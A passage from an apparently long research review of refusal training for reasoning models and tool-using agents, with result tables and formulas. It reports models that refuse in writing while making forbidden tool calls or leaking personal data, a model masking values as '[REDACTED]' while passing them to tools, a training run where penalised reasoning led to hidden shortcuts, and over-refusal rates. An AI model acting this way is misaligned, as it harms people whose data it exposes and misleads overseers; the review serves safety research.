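The harmful part has a weight of only 1/(k + 1), so each added layer of disguise reduces its weight. The number of safety judgements the trace needs before the model will refuse provably grows at least in proportion to k. The proof treats the trace as a set of examples from which a very simple model learns while it reads. It makes the idea precise but is only weak evidence of how large language models behave.

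RAPO first trains the model to begin every trace with a paragraph about safety, longer for more complex requests. Reinforcement learning then adds two scores:

reward = R + G

R is 1 if a judge finds that the safety paragraph suits the complexity of the request, 0 if it is too thin or too long, and −1 if it isn't about safety at all. G is 1 if the final answer is appropriate and −1 if it isn't. A suitable paragraph followed by a refusal of the payroll request earns 2, while a rambling one followed by the same refusal earns 1.

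Each cell in the next table gives, in percent, the rate of harmful compliance on WildJailbreak, the rate of over-refusal on XSTest and the score on MMLU-Pro. A reply counted as harmful if either its reasoning trace or its answer was harmful.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | R1-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 / 0.8 / 63.0 | 70.9 / 2.4 / 41.9 | 68.7 / 4.0 / 31.2 |
| STAR-1 | 21.3 / 10.0 / 60.1 | 21.8 / 26.0 / 40.7 | 49.4 / 22.2 / 30.7 |
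| Rewards for the answer only | 38.5 / 4.8 / 61.6 | 31.4 / 5.0 / 41.6 | 42.5 / 4.8 / 30.6 |
| RAPO | 7.4 / 9.6 / 60.3 | 15.8 / 8.8 / 41.1 | 5.6 / 6.4 / 30.3 |

RAPO reduced harmful compliance the most in all three models, but it also caused some over-refusal and lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score by 2.7 points. It isn't clear that the improvement came from matching the length of the reasoning to the risk. In Qwen3-1.7B, the opening stage of supervised training brought harmful compliance down to 36.1%. Adding only the reward for the safety paragraph lowered it to 34.4%, while adding only the reward for the answer lowered it to 22.3%. Adding both lowered it to 15.8%, so the paragraph reward was useful mainly in combination with the answer reward.

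### Rewarding and penalising what the trace contains

RAPO scores part of the trace, and Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) go further in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*. They counted how often either the trace or the answer was safe but the other wasn't. This happened in 24% of R1-8B's runs on StrongReject and in none of GPT-OSS-20B's. They call the mismatch deceptive, though a model that reasons unsafely and then refuses isn't necessarily trying to deceive.

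They blame rewards that depend only on the answer. In three models, the activations for harmful and harmless requests differed more at the start of the answer than at the start of the trace. But when the answer starts, the model's context also includes its trace, which usually discusses the harm, so the difference could arise without such rewards. Two of the three models, R1-8B and R1-14B, learned by imitating traces and had no reinforcement learning of their own.

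Their method, SARA, gives a harmful request the reward

reward = ½ · C · (1 − k/N) + ½ · A

C is a score for the safety of the whole trace, and A is a score for the safety of the answer, both between 0 and 1. N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the number before the first sentence that both identifies the harm and rejects it. If there is no such sentence, k equals N. If a trace about the payroll request has 20 sentences and the sixth is the first to identify the fraud as harmful and reject it, then k is 5. With C = 0.8 and A = 1, the reward is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

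Like RECAP, SARA uses flawed openings for half of its training requests. Each cell below gives two percentages, first for a Qwen3-8B model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 and then for R1-14B. Safety-aware traces contain at least one sentence identifying the harm and redirecting the reasoning away from it.

| Training | Harmful compliance | Safety-aware traces | Helpfulness, OR-Bench | MMLU-Pro |
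|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 / 36.0 | 56.6 / 33.8 | 67.6 / 97.8 | 61.0 / 56.2 |
| STAR-1 | 19.2 / 33.0 | 59.6 / 42.6 | 49.9 / 90.2 | 61.9 / 59.2 |
| SafeChain | 20.8 / 17.8 | 49.6 / 48.0 | 83.2 / 69.3 | 60.2 / 59.4 |
| SafePath | 19.6 / 15.8 | 49.4 / 45.8 | 75.4 / 66.1 | 59.0 / 58.8 |
| RECAP | 1.2 / 3.4 | 71.0 / 75.8 | 67.0 / 99.6 | 62.3 / 55.7 |
| SARA | 4.6 / 5.0 | 72.8 / 80.4 | 91.2 / 96.8 | 61.7 / 56.6 |

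Training the first model to imitate ideal traces did little to improve its safety, and SafeChain and SafePath made R1-14B safer but much less helpful. Both reinforcement learning methods did far better. STAR-1 is at some disadvantage in this comparison because the harmful test requests came from the SafeChain collection, which supplied training requests for all the other methods.

RECAP, which never scores the trace, produced slightly fewer harmful answers than SARA and almost as many safety-aware traces. The difference in traces was larger when the test supplied a flawed opening. In that test, SARA's added reward made more of the first model's traces safety-aware (75%, against 58% for RECAP) but did not make its answers safer (97% were safe, against 99% for RECAP).

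Safer traces are still worth having, because a trace may itself contain harmful instructions that a user can read. It's less certain that a safer-looking trace reflects a change in how the model reaches its answer. SARA's training rewards traces that satisfy a particular judge, and the evaluation uses the same kind of judge to count safety-aware traces, so a model could improve its score just by learning which sentences the judge accepts. The reward formula also gives 0.5 both to a perfect trace followed by a harmful answer and to a safe answer that follows a trace in which the model never recognises the harm.

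*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published on October 13, 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in discussion therefore didn't show that the model was behaving better. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

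The risk follows from what such a penalty can detect:

P(openly discussed shortcut) = P(shortcut) · P(discussed | shortcut)

A model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of those it takes, and the penalty alone doesn't favour taking fewer. The same applies to refusal. If training penalises a trace for planning to forge the payroll email, the model may stop forging the email or just stop writing down the plan. Researchers who read traces to find the model's excuses for complying, as Yong and Bach did, would find fewer in either case.

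Google's case involved shortcuts and a penalty, so it doesn't prove that SARA or RAPO leads models to hide anything. Both methods also reward safe answers, which pushes the model to change its behaviour as well as its words. The supervised stage of deliberative alignment carries less of this risk, because the model imitates traces that match their answers and gains nothing by concealing a plan. It can still learn to write safety reasoning that has little influence on what it does. Researchers could test for this by changing the safety reasoning in a finished trace and checking whether the answer changes too. Peng and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing R1-8B's entire trace with a harmful one. After training with RECAP, 98% of the model's answers were still safe, compared with 70% after the same training without flawed openings. The model's refusals had become more robust, but in these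 cases they no longer depended on what the trace contained.

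## How often models refuse in words but act through tools

In October 2024, two groups tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them as agents. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2024) tested eight models on 100 harmful tasks, first as chat requests and then as instructions to an agent that could operate a web browser. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 had the smallest increases in compliance, reaching 11% and 10% as agents.

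An agent's input is much longer than a chat message, so the researchers also put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens in front of each chat request. Only Gemini 1.5 complied more often, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. In some logs, the agent wrote that it couldn't assist and then clicked the next button anyway.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks that each require several tool calls. GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the test tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2% and Mistral Large 2 1.1%. The researchers also wrote similar requests that a model could fulfil in chat, and compared refusal rates.

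| Model | Refused as agent (%) | Refused in chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8 | 88.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4 | 93.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6 | 95.5 |

All four models refused more often in chat than as agents, but the differences were far smaller than GPT-4o's in the browser study. The percentages are consistent with a set of 44 tasks and, if so, each Claude model refused three more tasks in chat. Adding an instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate as an agent from 48.9% to 82.6% on the test tasks.

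Other groups soon reported that models also refused less often when acting as agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a web agent that did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, though the same model refused all of them in chat. In another experiment, turning models into coding agents made them comply with harmful requests 1.6 times as often on average.

Developers have since replaced the models tested in the two 2024 studies, and some now publish separate results for malicious agent tasks. Researchers have also begun to compare what a model writes with what it does in the same run.

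### Six models in six regulated fields

Cartagena and Teixeira made that comparison in February 2026 with six models from leading developers. Each model acted as an assistant in drug trials, finance, education, personnel, law and computer infrastructure. It had four or five simulated tools that returned invented records, including personal data. For each field, the researchers wrote seven requests for data that the assistant should not retrieve and two harmless requests. Most of the seven used a known pressure tactic, such as a false claim of authority or an invented emergency.

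The researchers tested three versions of the standing instructions. The neutral version only told the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety version also told it to check that an action was authorised and to explain a refusal instead of calling a tool. The tool-encouraging version told it always to call the relevant tools before responding. The surrounding software either ran without monitoring, silently recorded forbidden calls, or blocked them. The researchers ran every combination three times, which produced 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of them on harmful requests.

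Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful-request runs under neutral, safety and tool-encouraging instructions, in that order.

| Model | Forbidden call | Forbidden call and written refusal | Forbidden call and personal data in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 / 5 / 26 | 2 / 1 / 4 | 11 / 1 / 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 / 27 / 84 | 21 / 7 / 28 | 46 / 19 / 54 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 / 43 / 76 | 4 / 5 / 8 | 48 / 33 / 55 |
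| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 / 62 / 50 | 4 / 7 / 1 | 42 / 32 / 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 / 36 / 75 | 8 / 6 / 9 | 46 / 22 / 48 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 / 40 / 85 | 7 / 4 / 8 | 57 / 31 / 62 |

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models avoided forbidden tool calls. Claude avoided them in 74% of runs under the tool-encouraging version and 95% under the safety version. GPT-5.2's rate rose more, from 16% to 73%.

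Much of the improvement under safety instructions came from models making no tool calls. The share of runs with no tool calls rose from 22% to 67% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 93% for Claude. Of the runs under safety instructions that did include a tool call, 67% to 87% included a forbidden one. The instructions made models less likely to use tools, but did much less to help them choose between permitted and forbidden calls.

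Unlike the other models, DeepSeek made fewer forbidden calls when encouraged to use tools. It also made fewer calls of every kind, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Even under safety instructions, models both refused in writing and made a forbidden tool call in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with harmful requests. Every model did this at least once. Models made forbidden calls in about 35% of the same set of runs, so only about one in seven runs with a forbidden call also included a written refusal.

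Some models often made forbidden tool calls in the same runs in which they refused in writing. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Claude's rate under the same instructions was 7.2%, and the other models' rates were in between. Under safety instructions, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

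In the logs, models arrived at forbidden calls in different ways. In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive values with "[REDACTED]" in its text while passing the real values to a tool. In one infrastructure run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to help bypass security, but then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and requested four production secrets. The software blocked the requests, but they would have succeeded in the unmonitored setting.

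Claude made the forbidden call in 254 runs in the unmonitored and recording settings. A keyword classifier labeled 222 of these as cases where the model acknowledged the risk and then acted. The classifier's accuracy is unknown, and legal terms such as "privilege" may have triggered it on their own.

### What counted as a call and what counted as a refusal

In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden. In the other two, drug trials and infrastructure, whether a call counted also depended on what the model asked the tool for. Of the 219 contradictory runs, 167 contained exactly one forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira find such runs hard to explain as exploration, but a model that looked at the data before deciding whether to help would also make one call and then refuse.

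This is more likely under the tool-encouraging instructions, which told models to call tools before responding, because a model that followed them could refuse only after making its call. GPT-5.2's rate of 79.3% comes from this condition, so it shows how unreliable refusals can become under such instructions but doesn't measure their reliability in general.

The researchers detected refusals by searching the final message for patterns such as "I cannot", weaker expressions of unwillingness and mentions of policy. A language model judge gave the same result as the pattern search in 97.1% of the cases it checked. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, the judge identified a refusal that the search had missed, which suggests that the published rates of contradiction are slightly too low.

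The setting that blocked forbidden calls may instead have inflated the count of refusals. When the software blocks a call, it returns the reason to the model, and an honest report to the user could easily contain "I cannot access these records" or mention a policy. The patterns could count that as a refusal even though the model had tried to comply. A final message also had to contain no personal data to count as a refusal, and blocking and redaction kept that data out.

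The published figures suggest that this matters. The rates in the table pool all three software settings and imply roughly 1,000 contradictory runs. A separate breakdown lists 511 in the unmonitored and recording settings, which made up two-thirds of the experiment. About half of the contradictions therefore came from the one-third of runs in which the software was blocking calls. Blocking can't explain the other 511, so the phenomenon is real, but it is probably less common than the pooled rates suggest.

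Blocking also did not reduce how often models attempted forbidden calls, and Cartagena and Teixeira report no detectable deterrent effect. However, the experiment could hardly have found one, because a single attempt was enough for a run to count, and a model learned that calls were blocked only after attempting one. Blocking did clearly limit the damage. Under neutral instructions, it reduced the share of runs that revealed personal data by 6 percentage points for Claude and up to 31 for GLM-4.7.

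The researchers used the harmless requests to check their scoring. These requests triggered the rule for forbidden calls in 3.8% of all runs, 14.2% of DeepSeek's and none of Claude's. Some of DeepSeek's apparent violations may therefore reflect its habit of calling tools more than necessary. The researchers did not report how often models refused the harmless requests, so the safety instructions' effect on legitimate users is unknown.

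The experiment also didn't test the models without tools, so it can't show how many of the same requests they would have refused in chat. It does show that a model's words and actions can conflict within a run, and that models often retrieve data they shouldn't.

### A transfer limit, with and without a transfer tool

Yu and colleagues did include such a condition in their March 2026 test of a $1,000 transfer limit. The rule also forbade splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. The 1,500 "scenarios" they report are runs of 250 prompts, each given to two models in three settings. In one setting the model had no tools. In the other two it had a transfer tool, and the software let forbidden transfers through in one and blocked them in the other.

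There were five kinds of request: plain requests, and requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed special authority, or described an emergency. The table gives the percentage of runs with tools in which the model attempted or made a forbidden transfer.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63 | 0 |
| Internal adjustment | 85 | 76 |
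| Arithmetic | 82 | 57 |
| Claimed authority | 44 | 26 |
| Emergency | 12 | 18 |

The paper's abstract contrasts rates of up to 85% with perfect compliance in text. Without the tool, a model could break the rule only by giving forbidden advice. But Mistral 7B gave such advice in 18% of runs without tools on the emergency requests, and it broke the rule in 18% of runs with them. For that model and those requests, there is no sign that the tool reduced compliance.

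Llama 3.1 is better evidence of a difference, because it gave no forbidden advice in any text run. In one example, it declined to transfer $2,000 when it had no tools, citing the limit. With the tool, it announced and made two transfers of $1,000, which the rule also prohibited. With tools, it broke the rule in 63% of runs even when the request applied no pressure. But these were ordinary business requests with a limit attached, so the failures were in following a rule and may have nothing to do with refusing harmful requests. Both models are also old and much weaker than those in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment.

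Yu and colleagues also argue that counting only completed violations underestimates the risk. On the arithmetic requests, they report that Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. The second figure is exactly half of the first, and half of the 100 runs with tools used software that blocked such transfers. The model probably behaved the same way with and without the blocking software, and the researchers divided the completed transfers by all 100 runs. If so, the gap between the two figures only reflects how often the software stepped in. They are still right to count attempts, because a blocked transfer does no damage but shows that the model didn't refuse.

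### When tools only inspect an image

A fairer comparison needs a violation that a model can commit both with and without tools. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, using models that read images as well as text. They collected 7,937 harmful requests from three test sets, each paired with an image. One example is a photograph of a theft with a question about how to do the same. The tools could enlarge part of the image, label its contents, read any text in it or run code on it. None could carry out the harmful act, so the harm could occur only in the written answer, which the same judge assessed in both conditions.

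The table gives the harmful compliance rate averaged over the three test sets, in percent.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.5 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.7 | 43.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.4 | 42.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6 | 41.0 |
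| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7 | 51.3 |
| AdaReasoner | 66.3 | 71.2 |

Every model complied more often when it had tools, on every test set. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points, far smaller than the largest differences in the other experiments. This may be partly because looking more closely at an image is a milder change than gaining the ability to send email or move money.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 545 requests with tools that it refused without them, but it also refused 214 with tools that it answered without them. For GPT-5.4, the numbers were 508 and 327. A study that looked only at requests the models had refused without tools would have missed the changes from answer to refusal, making the effect look much larger.

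The researchers also checked whether the difference came from their main instructions, which set out a long procedure for examining the image. With very short instructions, the average increase in the five proprietary models was 3.8 points, compared with 4.2 with the long ones. In a separate test, Google's own version of Gemini 3 Flash with built-in image tools complied with 48.2% of the requests, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version. The effect therefore isn't limited to the researchers' own software, though Google's two versions may differ in more than their tools.

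Takehi and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that the request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate between it and the answer. Among requests that a model refused when it had no tools, failures were close to zero when it made no tool call and became more common with each additional call. But the models chose how many calls to make. A model that is about to refuse has little reason to keep examining the image, so more calls could be a sign that it was already going to help.

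To test the idea more directly, the researchers discarded the model's answer, repeated the original request and image without mentioning safety, and had the model answer again. This reduced harmful compliance by 7.6% on average. That figure is probably a relative reduction, because the researchers call this a partial remedy. If so, the drop was about 3 percentage points, or half of the increase.

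However, repeating the request also prevented further tool calls and placed the new answer directly after a user's message, where models learn to refuse in chat. The improvement could come from that position rather than from reminding the model of the request. Repeating a harmless question at the same point, or repeating the request earlier while tools were still available, would help separate these explanations.

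The second proposed cause is that reporting what the tools found takes attention away from safety. To examine this, the researchers classified how each answer began when a model refused the same request both with and without tools.

| Opening of the answer | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 55.6 | 37.4 |
| Statement about safety | 25.8 | 10.3 |
| Description of the image | 18.6 | 52.3 |

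Tool use clearly changed how answers began. If refusal depends heavily on the first few words, an answer that begins with a description could more easily go on to help with the request. But all of these answers ended in refusal, so the table can't show that changing the opening leads to harmful compliance.

In a further test, the researchers gave models only the zoom tool and compared a working version with one that returned the original image unchanged. Harmful compliance was almost the same, at 34.0% and 34.2%. The zoomed image therefore made little difference, and something about calling the tool or receiving a result probably mattered more.

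### Developers' figures for malicious agents

The agent evaluations in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 cover malicious coding, malicious computer use and influence campaigns. In computer-use tests, a model operates software in an isolated environment. *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a commentary on Opus 4.6's safety, lists how often four earlier models refused malicious computer-use tasks without additional safeguards. The table compares these results with those from Anthropic's standard chat test in the default mode, showing both as failure rates.

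| Model | Chat: replies not graded harmless (%) | Computer use: malicious tasks not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 11.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 11.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.63 | 13.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.55 | 22.32 |

The failure rate was at least five times as high in computer use as in chat for every model, and about 25 times as high for the two Opus models. This is consistent with refusal transferring incompletely, but the table doesn't measure transfer, because the two tests use different requests. The computer-use tasks include surveillance and unauthorised data collection, where it may be harder to tell a malicious request from a legitimate one. The tests also count different kinds of failure. A model may fail to refuse a computer-use task and still not complete it, while a chat reply can count as harmless without being a refusal. In deployment,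 Anthropic adds instructions and classifiers that block some malicious actions, so these rates describe only the model's own refusals.

Later models haven't improved steadily on such tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety. In the same month, Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests more reliably but also refused more legitimate requests, so a higher refusal rate on agent tasks can partly reflect a greater reluctance to act in general.

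## Why access to tools lowers refusal

Giving a model tools usually changes several things at once. The instructions describe an agent, the input lists functions the model can call, and the user asks for an action instead of an answer. Any of these changes could lower refusal. Yu and colleagues compared models that had no tools with models that were using them, so they couldn't separate the causes. In September 2026, Rodríguez and colleagues changed one thing at a time and examined the models' activations. A month later, Gupta and colleagues tested whether restoring a weakened refusal signal would stop unsafe tool calls.

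### Five conditions between chat and a tool call

Rodríguez and colleagues used the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, each of which comes with the functions an agent would need to carry it out. They tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion weights. The five conditions differed only in the standing instructions, the available tools and one added sentence:

1. **Chat.** The model is a helpful assistant, and the added sentence asks for an answer in plain English.
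2. **Agent instructions.** The standing instructions describe an autonomous assistant that should call tools where possible, but there are no tools. The added sentence still asks for plain English.
3. **Visible tools.** The input lists the functions for the task and seven general tools, such as one for sending email. The instructions no longer tell the model to call them, and the added sentence asks for plain English.
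4. **Visible tools and a standing order.** This is the same as condition 3, but the instructions again tell the model to call tools where possible.
5. **Request for a call.** The added sentence now asks the model to carry out the task with the tools.

In conditions 2 to 5, the instructions also told the model to decide for itself which requests to carry out, so it had permission to decline. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

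| Model | 1. Chat | 2. Agent instructions | 3. Visible tools | 4. With standing order | 5. Request for a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94 | 96 | 55 | 40 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 97 | 81 | 73 | 30 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73 | 81 | 64 | 54 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97 | 99 | 79 | 74 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89 | 97 | 72 | 64 | 61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95 | 92 | 86 | 79 | 67 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94 | 94 | 87 | 85 | 78 |
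| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 98 | 89 | 83 | 79 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B looked equally safe in chat, and adding agent instructions made almost no difference to either. When the tools became visible, Llama's refusal rate dropped to 55%, although the user had asked for a written answer and nothing told the model to use a tool. The standing order lowered it by another 16 points, and the request for a tool call by another 30. Gemma's rate fell at the same three steps, but only by 7, 2 and 7 points. After all three changes, Llama refused one request in ten and Gemma almost four in five.

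Visible tools lowered refusal in all eight models. Agent instructions alone clearly raised it in two models and slightly lowered it in two others. Depending on the model, visible tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall in refusal without the standing order and 35% to 88% with it.

### What the first drop measures

The scoring method changed between conditions 2 and 3, where refusal first dropped sharply. In conditions 1 and 2, a language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. In conditions 3 to 5, a program checked whether the model had called one of the harmful task's functions. Llama-3.1-8B made such a call in about 45% of runs in condition 3, despite the request for plain English. The program would have missed a written answer that did the harm without a call, so visible tools may have lowered refusal even more than the table shows.

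Rodríguez and colleagues counted a failure in condition 3 only when the model made a tool call, so their result doesn't show that merely visible tools make models more willing to do harm in writing. This also helps reconcile their result with that of Takehi and colleagues, who looked at requests that models had refused without tools and found almost no failures in runs without a tool call.

The chat refusal rates may be somewhat too high. AgentHarm's tasks require actions, and a model without tools may decline an action because it can't perform it. The researchers therefore didn't count replies that cited only missing tools. But many refusals give no reason. In chat, Llama-3.1-8B answered 65% of harmful requests with a bare refusal. The models also refused 23% to 61% of the harmless tasks in chat, which suggests that some refusals had causes other than harm. Agent instructions without tools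 raised Llama-3.1-70B's refusal of harmless tasks from 25% to 66%, so such instructions can substantially affect refusal when the rate isn't already near its maximum.

A second experiment tested a different kind of harm, using 250 scenarios in which a model had to follow a rule against disclosing private information about other people. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of the forbidden disclosures in chat, but only 0.4% when asked to send the information with a tool. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 86.4% to zero. Gemma-4-12B's fell only from 56.4% to 48.4%, and GPT-OSS-20B's small decline could have been due to chance. The size of the effect depends on the kind of request as well as the model, but Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma models were again at opposite ends of the range.

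### A higher threshold for refusal

Models still carry information about harm when they have tools, and much of it has the same form as in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether losing this information could explain the drop in refusal. They calculated a harm direction for each format from the activations on harmful and harmless requests just before the reply begins, then used the chat direction to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the tool format. Its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.91, depending on the model, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 on chat requests.

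Access to tools raised the level of harm needed to produce a refusal. The researchers used the model's activations to place every request on a common harm scale, then compared refusal rates at similar points on it. In chat, the refusal rate was high across almost the whole scale, while with tools it was low up to a certain level of harm and then rose steeply. Among the third of requests that scored lowest for harm, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat, depending on the model. The difference was smaller among the third that scored highest.

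A simple way to write the idea is

P(refusal) = σ(k · (h − θ))

Here h is the harm reading, θ is the threshold, and k sets how steeply refusal rises near θ. The function σ runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when h = θ.

Requests can be placed on a scale from 0 to 10, with harmless ones near 0 and the most blatantly harmful near 10. A suspicious request to look up a colleague's address sits at 3, the forged payroll email at 5 and a plan for violence at 8. The model refuses requests above a threshold. In chat, the threshold is 1, so the model refuses all three. With tools, the threshold is 6, so the model still refuses the plan for violence but looks up the address and sends the forged email. Only the threshold has changed, not the position of any request. The numbers are invented, but the researchers propose this arrangement.

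In five of the eight models, even the harmful requests with the lowest readings were above the chat threshold, so refusal looked flat in chat. The experiment could therefore show that the threshold was higher with tools, but not exactly how much higher.

The comparison also assumes that a given reading means the same thing in both formats. The harm directions for chat and tool use had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71, so a single scale may measure one format better than the other. Harm readings were somewhat lower with tools in most models, but activations shifted about as far along random directions, so the shift wasn't specific to harm. A general shift could still weaken refusal if later parts of the model respond to the reading itself.

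The scale may also mix how harmful a request seems with how inclined the model is to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering along a harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along a refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing that judgement. Rodríguez and colleagues would have preferred to measure refusal directly, but most models complied too rarely in chat to calculate a refusal direction there. They used the harm direction instead because the two were closely aligned where the researchers could compare them.

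### Partly different neurons

If both formats use the same internal signal for harm, the same neurons should produce it. Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much each neuron in four late layers contributed to the signal. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by how strongly its output points along the harm direction. For neuron j, let Δ_tool(j) be the difference between its average contributions on harmful and harmless requests with tools, and let Δ_chat(j) be the same difference in chat. The researchers ranked neurons by

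q(j) = |Δ_tool(j)| − |Δ_chat(j)|

A neuron with a difference of 0.9 with tools and 0.2 in chat has a q of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so it matters mostly when the model has tools. A strongly negative q means the neuron matters mostly in chat.

Within one format, the pattern of contributions was almost identical on two separate halves of the requests, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 in seven models. Between formats, the correlation was only 0.11 to 0.45. The researchers then set the highest-ranked neurons to their average activation on harmless requests and measured the harm signal in the final layer. With at least 800 neurons changed, the signal in each format fell more when they changed that format's neurons than when they changed the other format's neurons or random neurons with similar overall contributions.

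This held for all seven models with a conventional architecture, but not for GPT-OSS-20B, which sends each token through only some of its components. The same test on attention heads gave no consistent result, and in 8 of 28 comparisons the other format's heads had the larger effect. The neuron experiment is still good evidence that models partly compute harm differently in the two formats. But it measured the harm signal, not whether the model refused, so it doesn't show that the separate neurons cause the higher threshold.

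When models had tools, automated changes to the input also overcame their refusals more easily than in chat, even for requests that a model initially refused in both formats.

### Requests refused in chat and carried out with tools

Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts in 768 matched groups, each with a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and pressure to comply. Half of the groups contain harmful requests, so each model received 384 harmful requests in each version. The models could use five functions in each field, including ones to place a trade, retrieve a patient's record and change a student's grade.

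In the table, the first two columns after the model's name cover all harmful requests. The next two divide those requests by whether the model refused them in chat. The figures for requests it didn't refuse follow from the other columns. The last column gives conditioned divergence under pressure. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat | Unsafe call under pressure, if refused in chat |
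|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 54 | 52 | 62 | 66 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 35 | 29 | 41 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 29 | 23 | 48 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 17 | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 11 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

The fourth column shows conditioned divergence under ordinary tool prompts. Every model made fewer unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat than on other requests, so chat refusals had some predictive value. Llama's rate of unsafe calls was about half as high on refused requests. Qwen's was only slightly lower, so its chat refusals only weakly predicted what it would do with a tool. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, yet Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. Model size doesn't explain the ranking either, since Mistral and Command R were far apart despite having about 7 billion weights each.

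Pressure clearly raised divergence only in Qwen and Mistral, so most of the failures didn't depend on pressure. Standing instructions had a larger effect. Adding a safety reminder reduced divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma, from 37% to 11% in Llama and from 63% to 39% in Qwen. Instructions that encouraged tool use roughly doubled divergence in Mistral and Command R, but not in the other three models.

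Some models wrote a refusal and made the tool call in the same reply. A user asked Gemma to "quietly" retrieve a patient's full record without an access request. Gemma replied that it couldn't and called this a violation of privacy, but its reply also included a call for the record with its protected health information. In another case, it offered to demonstrate how it would search a privileged legal file and added that it had only simulated the call, but the software recorded a real one. The model may have written the call as an example and so confused describing an action with taking it, but the result would be the same for the file's owner.

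### Restoring the refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues next looked for a cause in the models' activations. They calculated a refusal direction from the chat prompts, as Arditi and colleagues had done. The refusal signal for a prompt is how far its activation lies along this direction just before the reply.

On 96 matched pairs of harmful requests, the signal was weaker with tools in every model except Llama. Within the tool format, a weaker signal also predicted an unsafe call in all five models, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. Llama had the highest AUROC even though tools didn't lower its signal on average. So in Llama, the signal helps predict which requests will lead to unsafe calls but doesn't explain why tools make failures more common.

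To test for causation, the researchers gave each tool prompt the signal from its matching chat prompt. If s_chat and s_tool are the two signals, h is the activation with tools and r is the refusal direction with length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h + (s_chat − s_tool) · r

If the signal is 8 in chat and 3 with tools, this adds 5 along the refusal direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The table gives the results, in percent, for 300 harmful prompts per model.

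| Model | Unsafe calls before | Share of these prevented | Share prevented because the model made no call | Unsafe share of the calls that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 24 | 15 | 89 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 | 13 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61 | 13 | 9 | 96 |
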